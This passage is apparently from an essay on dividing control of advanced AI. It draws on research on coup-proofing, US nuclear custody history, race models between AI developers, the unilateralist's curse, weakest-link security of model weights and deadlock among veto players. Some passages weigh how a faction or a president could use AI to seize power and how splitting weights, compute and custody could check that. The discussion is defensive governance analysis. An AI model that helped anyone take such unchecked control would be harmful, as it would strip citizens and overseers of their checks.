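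*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) compared countries' security forces over time and examined sixteen coup attempts in detail. Rulers who counterbalanced the army with other security forces didn't face fewer coup attempts, but the attempts against them were less likely to succeed. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. For a later book, De Bruin compiled records of how security forces in 110 countries were supervised, equipped and deployed over fifty years, which helped her identify the ones that could oppose the army (De Bruin, 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

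Counterbalancing could work by making plots harder to organize, since the commanders of separate forces rarely meet. It could also give some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, because new rulers might disband the old ruler's guard. De Bruin found much more evidence for the second explanation in the sixteen cases, twelve of which were failed coups. This is close to Madison's idea that officials will defend an office if they lose something when it loses power. But a new force can also anger the army, which De Bruin argues provokes coups.

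A ruler's yearly chance of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 4% and half of attempts succeed, so the ruler's yearly risk is 2%. If a counterweight such as a new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 7% in its first year, the risk that year is 2.1%. If the chance of an attempt then returns to 4%, the risk falls to 1.2%. A counterweight could therefore make a ruler safer in the long run but increase the danger when it is first created.

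The type of force may affect coup risk. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarized police had no clear effect. Presidential guards may still make coups less likely to succeed. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examined coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard.

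Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book and has done related research, was unimpressed by counterbalancing's power to prevent coups and wanted the result on coup success tested with other measures. Even if that result holds, a coup that meets armed resistance can become a war. De Bruin compares a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with a 1965 coup there that escalated into civil war, and finds that armed counterweights make escalation more likely.

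### Civil war and fighting power

Counterbalancing may also make rebellions more likely. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell (2014) studied 49 African states from 1970 to 2000 and estimated the yearly chance of a new civil conflict, defined as one that killed at least 25 people in a year. The ten-year figures in the table assume a constant yearly risk.

| Effective number of armed organizations | Risk of a new conflict in one year | Risk over ten years |
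|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

The "effective number" gives large forces more weight than small ones. If s is each force's share of the country's armed personnel, the number is 1 / Σ s². Two equal forces count as two, but an army with 80% of the personnel and a guard with 20% count as about 1.5. The same formula would be useful for AI. If one of five developers has 80% of the computing power and the others have 5% each, the effective number of developers is also about 1.5.

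Powell argues that rulers with divided forces struggle against rebels partly because separate forces coordinate badly. In one conflict, Zaire's air force accidentally bombed its own side's soldiers. Another reason is that rulers give their guards the best training and equipment but refuse to send them into battle. Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire's president, kept his presidential division out of the fighting even when the regular army was failing.

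*Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell, 2017), a later study of 107 authoritarian countries between 1971 and 2011, found that counterbalancing raised the risk of civil conflict only where the risk of a coup was high. For a country with an effective number of three, the yearly risk of civil conflict was 1.5% when a coup was very unlikely, 2.7% when the predicted chance of a coup attempt was 10%, and 5.8% when it was 20%.

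Iraq in 2014 fits this explanation. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki directly controlled a special operations force of about 10,000. In June, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. In August, amid rumors of a coup, Maliki stationed elite troops around Baghdad.

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared the battlefield performance of North and South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and of Iran and Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. Regimes that seriously feared coups tended to waste their military strength. Saddam Hussein, for example, limited his army's training, split up its command and restricted communication between officers.

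By 1986, Iranian troops were about 100 kilometers from Baghdad. Saddam reversed nearly all of these practices, expanded the Republican Guard and sent most of it to the front, where it fought well. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) uses declassified documents to trace the improvement to a change in which threats Saddam feared most. Comparing the same ruler's army at two points in a war gives better evidence than comparing different countries, although chemical weapons and foreign help also contributed to Iraq's improvement.

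Saddam got this result without merging his forces, and he still kept a smaller guard in Baghdad against a coup. Much of the damage had come from keeping officers untrained and unable to talk to each other. A government can train its officers and let them communicate without putting every unit under one commander. For AI, this suggests that separate testing bodies should share their findings even if they make decisions independently.

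### Which came first

Leaders who fear a coup have the most reason to divide their forces. If a coup attempt follows, the new force may have provoked it, or the leader may have seen it coming. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin acknowledges she can't tell from her data which happened.

In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) compared changes over time and found that dictators counterbalanced moderately more after surviving a coup attempt. This could make counterbalancing look more effective than it is, because a ruler who has just defeated a coup may also have arrested the most capable plotters. It could also look less effective than it is if rulers divide their forces mainly when they face unusually strong enemies. Powell's studies have a similar problem, because a weak state may attract both coups and rebellions, although his estimates account for factors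 such as national income.

The finding that counterweights help defeat coups is still believable because the case studies show soldiers resisting, but the claim that they provoke coups is less certain. Success in these studies means that the ruler survived, and many of the rulers were dictators. A presidential guard that protects the president from the army does nothing to protect citizens from the president. If a president split military AI among several agencies, a disloyal general would find it harder to seize power, but the president could still give orders to all of the agencies. De Bruin also limits her argument to traditional military coups, which excludes leaders who illegally stay in office, and to countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has.

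### The civilian commission and the joint committee

The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first American nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, transferred the program to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians that took over in January 1947. The program remained centralized because the government kept a monopoly on nuclear material, but its functions were divided. The commission designed, built and stored the bombs, while the armed forces prepared to deliver them.

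Officers could make recommendations to the Atomic Energy Commission through a military liaison committee, but the committee had no final authority, according to the Nuclear Museum. The military therefore couldn't decide by itself how many bombs to build or what kind. The commission still depended on the president, who chose the commissioners with the Senate's approval and settled the commission's disputes with the military.

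Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Commission* recounts. Critics had long complained that the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The original division between civilian builders and military users remains. The Department of Energy designs and produces the country's nuclear weapons, and the military deploys them.

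The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, no more than five of them from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a duty that Congress later extended to the Defense Department. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could also send bills to both houses. Its members therefore had secret information and the means to act on it, a combination that Congress lacks with frontier AI.

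The committee sometimes used its position to question the executive. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, who directed the committee's staff, recounts that it met in secret with officials on February 2, 1960, to discuss custody of nuclear weapons and their transfer to NATO allies. The issue became a public dispute the next day, when a well-informed newspaper story appeared in the morning, President Eisenhower discussed the issue publicly, and the committee's chairman responded with a statement that afternoon.

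But the committee did little to slow the growth of the arsenal. Many of its members wanted more weapons and more nuclear power plants, and their privileged access gave them a stake in the program's success. Other committees resented its control of the subject, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar committee for AI would need term limits and some members skeptical of the technology.

### Who held the bombs

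From 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had physical custody of the bombs, so the armed forces could not use one until civilians handed it over. *Guarding the guardians*, a history of custody policy, calls this approach "assertive control". The Pentagon asked for the weapons in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and Truman refused because he didn't want a military officer deciding when to drop a bomb.

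This division was practical because the nuclear cores of early bombs were separate from the rest of the weapon. The military could hold the casings and explosives while the commission kept the cores. In August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, the United States moved some non-nuclear parts to bases in Britain, according to a White House paper that Belk passed to the national security adviser in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

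On April 6, 1951, Truman told Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he was transferring a small number of complete bombs to the Air Force. According to a Department of Energy history, Chinese and Soviet forces were gathering near Korea, and Truman feared they would drive the Americans out. He hadn't consulted the commission before deciding on the transfer, which ended a little over four years of exclusive civilian custody.

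The exception soon became policy. In September 1952, the government adopted the *NSC Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (see The President and the Bomb), under which the Defense Department would hold all the weapons overseas and any that it needed at home for military readiness. The Atomic Energy Commission would hold the rest. A 1956 agreement between the commission and the department weakened civilian custody further. Once a senior commander declared a "defense emergency" and the local commander presented a certificate with the right code word, each civilian custodian had to release every finished weapon immediately. The custodians could check that the request was genuine, but they had no power to refuse it.

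Two other changes made civilian custody harder to maintain. Soviet bombers and then missiles reduced the warning time before an attack, so commanders wanted their weapons close at hand. Engineers also began sealing the cores inside the bombs, so civilians could no longer hold back the core while the military kept the rest. In 1967, President Johnson gave the military custody of the last finished weapons still in civilian hands. Presidents had given up civilian custody in stages over sixteen years, each time for a plausible military reason, without any law ending it.

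In 1960, members of the joint committee visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop a foreign crew from taking off with them. In 1962, President Kennedy restored some of the lost control by ordering coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Soldiers can keep a locked weapon ready but cannot use it without a code that someone else holds.

### A second laboratory

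Until 1952, the Los Alamos laboratory designed all American nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a competitor. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea because a second laboratory would compete for scarce experts. The joint committee supported Teller, and the Air Force considered funding a laboratory of its own. The commission gave way, and the Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952.

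Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later, which suggests that Teller had exaggerated how slowly the lab was working. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than its designers expected. Livermore later became a strong competitor and designed the warhead for the Navy's first submarine-launched missiles.

The new laboratory ended Los Alamos's monopoly on expert advice. If Los Alamos called a design impossible or unsafe, officials could now ask experts whose reputations didn't depend on Los Alamos. This division has lasted more than seventy years, and the two laboratories still review each other's work. It probably survived because each laboratory had its own staff and supporters in Congress, and because the military liked having a choice of designs.

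Competition also gave each laboratory a reason to promote new weapons, and Teller became a leading opponent of limits on nuclear testing. The rivalry limited technical mistakes much better than it limited the arms race. Both laboratories depended on the same government agency for money, so neither could do much about a presidential decision. A second AI developer could similarly find flaws in the first one's models while pressuring it to move faster.

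### One person's order

None of these divisions gave anyone a veto over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 1946 act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so Truman could end civilian custody of a bomb with an order. The 1952 settlement on custody also left the president alone to decide whether to use the weapons. Eisenhower later gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him, which increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war but added no new check.

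Launching a nuclear weapon takes more than one person, and the officers who turn the keys could refuse. But they are trained to check that an order is authentic, and they have little time or information to judge whether it is wise. So although several people must carry out the order, only one has to approve it.

The usual defense of this arrangement is that a missile from Russia could arrive in about thirty minutes, and a president who needed Congress's consent might lose the chance to respond. That argument is much weaker for a deliberate first strike, when there is time to consult, but Congress has never required a second approval even in that case.

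### Bombs and weights

Custody worked for nuclear weapons partly because their material was scarce. Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium took enormous plants, and a guard could count the cores in a vault to see if one was missing. An AI model's weights are a computer file, and a trillion of them stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

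Computing power is a closer match for nuclear material because it is expensive and hard to hide. If one body held a model's weights and another controlled the data centers, neither could run the model alone. Control of nuclear bombs was once divided in a similar way, with the Atomic Energy Commission holding the cores and the Air Force holding the casings, until new designs sealed the cores inside the bombs. Better hardware could end such a division for AI, because more machines would be able to run a stolen copy of the weights.

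A nuclear strike also required many people. In the late 1940s, a trained team took about two days to assemble a single bomb, and an aircrew then had to deliver it. Running an AI model takes only a few people, and the model can replace some of the soldiers and officials who might have objected. The guards in De Bruin's cases resisted coups because they had positions to lose, which an AI system does not. A rival AI project can therefore counter a takeover only if the people running it would lose something in the takeover and can act in time.

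Governments also use AI differently from nuclear weapons. A bomb can deter an enemy for decades while in storage, so civilian custody caused little disruption in peacetime. But a model is useful only when it is running, and a custodian who had to release it for every memo and translation would soon approve requests without reviewing them. Custody makes more sense for a short list of dangerous uses, like the one in O'Keefe's advice-and-consent proposal, than for a whole model. Proposals to split functions within an AI project therefore have to specify which uses require a custodian's approval.

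The erosion of civilian custody is the part of this history most likely to recur with AI. A rival's progress or a cyberattack would give an administration a reason to take temporary control of a model, and officials would then find reasons to keep it. Truman's 1951 transfer of nuclear weapons had no expiry date. An emergency transfer of AI should expire on a set date unless Congress extends it.

The case for letting one person decide is also weaker for most government uses of AI than for nuclear weapons. Defending a network against an attack may require a decision within seconds, but no one has to decide within thirty minutes whether to search every citizen's records or send autonomous weapons into an American city. Requiring a second approval from someone the president can't dismiss would delay these decisions by only hours or days, and it would restrain the president, which civilian custody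 of nuclear weapons never did.

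## How divided authority fails: races, unilateral release and deadlock

Requiring a second approval restrains only those who have to get it. If one AI developer has to wait and its rivals don't, a less careful rival may get ahead. If every developer and agency has to wait for all the others, useful work and useful regulation may never start. Divided authority can fail because too many centers of authority can act alone or because too many can block action, and a country can have both problems at once.

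### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

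The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, a team can easily beat a more capable rival by skimping on safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

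s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Cutting enmity to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at 1.

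| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's lead over second place limits how much safety it chooses. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader with a lead of 1 or more takes every precaution. The gap between the top two teams can therefore matter more than the number of teams.

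Adding teams can even reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Weak teams take more risks but rarely win, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still favor encouraging groups to merge, and think splitting teams would help only in very specific situations.

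Nobody can measure µ or e for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does.

### Why one developer's restraint may not spread

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes a disaster more likely. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect the race to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

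In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much competition adds to the danger. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of each new level of capability.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
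|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| One common speed rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% figure from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that three developers would race at that scenario's speed. The other rows show what the model implies if those assumptions are right.

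A common rule would justify some delays that a racing developer would reject. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.25%, which covers the cost of waiting for profits. A racing developer would delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.75%, and its fear of losing the commercial prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points.

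Safety spending alone doesn't remove that fear. If every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because developers would respond by racing faster. Gan points out that the White House accord of September has this weakness because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution, according to the University of Chicago. Gan's model gives a narrower answer. Suppose the winner's prize is worth Π, and each developer keeps a business worth B whether it wins or loses. When one of N evenly matched developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if

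Π / B > N × (N − 2)

With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business each developer keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. One developer's restraint is therefore more likely to spread when that developer has few competitors. This is a good argument for binding every developer to the same rule, but a weaker one for merging developers, because the model leaves out what a faction could do if it controlled the only project.

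### When rivals pace themselves

A race isn't inevitable, even without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm's AI capability can. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

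The outcome depends on four numbers. The effective hazard, λ, summarizes how dangerous it is to race, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
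- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

Firms can pace themselves because each expects the other to start racing if it cheats. That threat works only if the other firm notices the cheating. A firm that can hide a new model for months before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing therefore fails if firms can hide new models for too long.

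This result differs from the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because developers in the two models can respond to information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also slow down together and watch each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can be harmful or helpful in a model of states, which compete less when they discover they are far apart. On balance, openness looks more useful for frontier AI, where developers make many decisions over several years. But it needs to come with an agreement to slow down, because knowing who is ahead could otherwise intensify the race.

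An experiment with people supports the concern about close rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. They took the risky option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just taken it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis. Each player's risk was also private, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin both.

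Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on how firms weigh a disaster. Firms count it only as lost profit, so a firm that thinks the danger is small will race even if the public has far more to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

### The unilateralist's curse

That disagreement is dangerous when anyone can act alone, even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the common good but make independent errors in judging a project. If any member can go ahead alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

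Let V be the project's true value, and suppose each person's estimate equals V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N people mistakes a harmful project for a good one is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50%, and with five it is 58%.

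In 1859, Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released one or two dozen rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published their explanation because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Four governments are thought to have already known the secret, and each had kept it.

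Publishing a frontier model's weights fits this pattern closely. Several developers may hold models of similar ability, and one that sincerely believes in open research can decide for all of them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy, two of which concern how members use evidence. Members can share their evidence before anyone acts, though discussion may not settle the disagreement and may itself spread dangerous information. Each member can also demand stronger evidence than they would alone, because the person about to act has probably overestimated the project's value the most. For projects whose values are centered on zero, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. At that threshold, the chance that one of four people carries out the harmful project falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead falls from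 99.9% to 94%.

The members can also leave the decision to the group. A majority vote among five members would approve the harmful project only 3% of the time. In 1974, American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the following year.

Deciding by vote requires settling who can vote. If only organizations able to build a frontier model could take part, the vote would leave out those that chose not to build one because they thought it too dangerous, and so would favor the optimists. Following national law doesn't solve the problem either, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

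Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a serious objection to deferring to the group. The papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have approved, and that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well more than those that didn't. The objection is strongest when a leak would expose the conduct of the people voting. It is weak for publishing model weights, where the main concern is irreversible harm to outsiders. A rule against unilateral release should therefore protect employees who report abuses.

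### The weakest security

A developer that decides against publishing its weights can still lose them to a thief. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained this kind of problem in 1983 with an imaginary round island whose residents each build a section of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so the whole island is only as safe as that section. Economists call such shared protection a weakest-link good. If the residents are alike, each has a reason to build as high as the others, but a poor or careless resident limits everyone's protection.

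If five developers have models of similar ability, a thief needs to steal from only one. Suppose four of them each have a 1% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 23%. Halving the risk at all four of the safer developers lowers that chance only to 22%, while halving it at the fifth lowers it to 14%.

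Recent breaches suggest that developers' defenses are imperfect. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a security firm whose AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, and prosecutors' claim that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Neither incident shows that anyone could have taken the model weights. Chinese laboratories have also used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models, presumably by training their own systems on the models' answers, which doesn't require access to the weights.

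The sea wall comparison fits less well when developers are unequal, because a thief gains less from stealing the fifth-best model than the best. Security rules should therefore depend on what a model can do, whoever owns it. A minimum standard, with government help for developers that can't meet it, would achieve more than further precautions at the strongest company.

For safety discoveries, by contrast, only the best effort counts, because if one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to control AI agents, everyone can use it. Hirshleifer called this a best-shot good. Having several developers gives the public more chances at such a discovery, but it also gives thieves more targets.

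### Whether rivals can keep each other safe

Competition can also reward safety. A bank or hospital won't keep buying a model that leaks its records, and a developer that finds a fault in a rival's product has a commercial reason to publicize it. Rivals also have the skill to find such faults. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, for example, reviewed each other's weapon designs. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, adds that a system may need some safety to work in the real world.

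Some firms may even hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause either premature release or excessive waiting, and that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. They treat excessive waiting as a loss, though some of it would be welcome for a dangerous system.

How much customers reward safety depends on what they are buying. The national security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that companies' business strategies may raise or lower customers' demand for safety and security. A hospital will pay for accurate answers, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for a stranger to turn into a weapon, because most of that benefit goes to people outside the hospital.

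Rivals can test a released product, but they can't expose faults in a model that a developer uses only internally, and racing gives developers more reason to keep secrets. With only a few companies, each may also keep quiet about the others' faults to avoid scrutiny of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had made caution part of its public identity, dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. So a reputation for safety can be worth money without keeping a company from racing. Competition is a useful check on visible faults that hurt customers, but it is a poor substitute for rules on catastrophic risk.

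### Too many people who can block

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can spoil a project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If the members judge a good resolution independently and each can make mistakes, the most pessimistic member determines whether it passes. A strict global limit on AI development could fail this way even if nearly every country wanted it.

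*The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, by the law professor Michael Heller, describes how people underuse a resource when too many owners can each block its use. Heller calls such a resource an "anticommons", in contrast to a commons, which people overuse because nobody can keep them out. He noticed the problem in Moscow in the 1990s, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. Opening a shop required the consent of several bodies.

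Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model this formally with a village parking lot. Suppose a space is worth 120 − Q to each driver when Q cars are parked there. If parking is free, 120 cars arrive, and the crowding makes the lot no better than the free parking a mile away. A single owner would charge 60, admit 60 cars and collect 3,600, the most the lot can be worth.

Now suppose drivers need both a green permit from one person and a red permit from another. If the red permit costs R, the green seller earns the most by charging (120 − R)/2. The red seller reasons the same way, so both end up charging 40. The total price is 80, only 40 cars park, and the lot earns 3,200. Each seller keeps the whole gain from raising their price but shares the loss of customers with the other.

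With n sellers, each charges 120/(n + 1), and use falls to 1/(n + 1) of what it would be with no charge. One seller therefore cuts use to a half, and five cut it to a sixth. In the opposite arrangement, n people each have the right to let cars in, but none has the right to keep out cars that the others let in.

| People with rights over the lot | Cars if each can block | Cars if each can admit but not block | Value of the lot in either case |
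|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

When five people can each block access, exactly as much value is lost as when five can each grant it, provided that value falls linearly, as it does here. In both cases, each person ignores the harm to the others.

In this example, it is a benefit that one owner halves use of the lot, because the free lot was too crowded to be worth anything. But using an AI model doesn't necessarily make it less useful to others. If the use is harmless and costs nothing to supply, free access is best. In that case, by the same arithmetic, a single seller destroys 25% of the possible benefit and five sellers destroy 69%. If many of the uses would harm outsiders, regulation is meant to block some of them.

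Buchanan and Yoon accept that officials differ from permit sellers, since officials don't keep the fees and usually need a reason to refuse. But five agencies can each ask an AI developer for another test or another month without bearing the consequences of the total delay. Buchanan met a similar problem in Sardinia, where an investor who wanted to build a resort needed permits from separate tourism, hotel and wildlife agencies. Permit sellers could agree on a joint price or merge their permits, but one who is firmly opposed to the project may refuse any offer. Agencies that review AI could at least share one set of tests and one deadline.

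### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis applied similar reasoning to whole governments in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more, and when each one's members are more united.

Suppose AI rules can range in strictness from 0 to 10. The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and the current law is at 4. The House will refuse anything stricter, while the Senate and president will refuse anything looser, so the law stays at 4. Any other law between 3 and 7 would be equally impossible to change. Adding a fourth veto player that prefers 6 does not affect this range, because 6 is already within it. Adding one that prefers 9 widens the range to between 3 and 9.

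The number of agencies is therefore a poor predictor of deadlock. Two agencies that disagree strongly may never approve a rule that five agencies with the same goals might approve as quickly as one.

Stability protects people from rash laws, but it also preserves bad ones. Tsebelis argued that stability gives judges and officials more freedom, because legislators who can't agree on a new law can't overrule them either. Suppose the president in the example finds an old statute that allows the executive to move the policy to 7, and does so. The House and Senate would both prefer 4, but the president can veto a bill to restore it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house.

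### How deadlock strengthens the executive

Hamilton explained in Federalist 70 why power tends to move this way. One person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", and a group usually can't. He thought slowness was often an advantage in a legislature, where disagreement encourages careful debate, but dangerous in an executive that has to respond to an attack. The Roman republic had repeatedly turned to a dictator in emergencies, and Hamilton wanted a strong president partly so that Americans would not have to. His argument assumes that the legislature eventually decides. If it doesn't, the president can use the office's speed to make policy as well as carry it out.

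In "The Perils of Presidentialism" (1990), the political scientist Juan Linz described a deeper problem with presidential systems. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle determines which should prevail. A parliament can replace a prime minister who loses its support, but a president normally serves a fixed term. A long deadlock may tempt the president to bypass the legislature, or tempt the army to intervene. Linz thought the United States had avoided this partly because its parties were loose enough for presidents to find allies in the other party. That explanation is less reassuring now that the parties are more sharply divided.

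Linz's critics doubt that presidential government causes democracies to collapse. Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart argued in 1997 that many presidential democracies failed in poor countries where any democracy would have struggled, and that presidential democracies do better when presidents have limited powers to make law. José Antonio Cheibub, in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), found that deadlock didn't explain the failures. Presidential systems more often followed military rule, and their armies remained a threat. This evidence suggests that deadlock over AI policy is unlikely to bring down American democracy on its own. It also suggests that what a president may do when Congress does nothing deserves attention.

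American AI policy in 2025 and 2026 shows a milder version of the problem. During the attempt to add a ban on state AI laws to the 2025 defense bill, LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* predicted that Congress would probably pass nothing, because a bill needed 60 Senate votes and the parties were so polarized. The attempt failed, and Trump issued the December order against state laws instead. Legal experts told Axios that the order's threat to withhold internet grants could conflict with Congress's control over spending.

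The order affected state legislatures without any court ruling. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) describes a Utah bill on developers' safety and transparency that passed a committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. Work on an Arizona bill to label misleading AI-generated media also stopped after the order. Ko and Stroud, who were involved in the early discussions there, say only that the order may be part of the reason.

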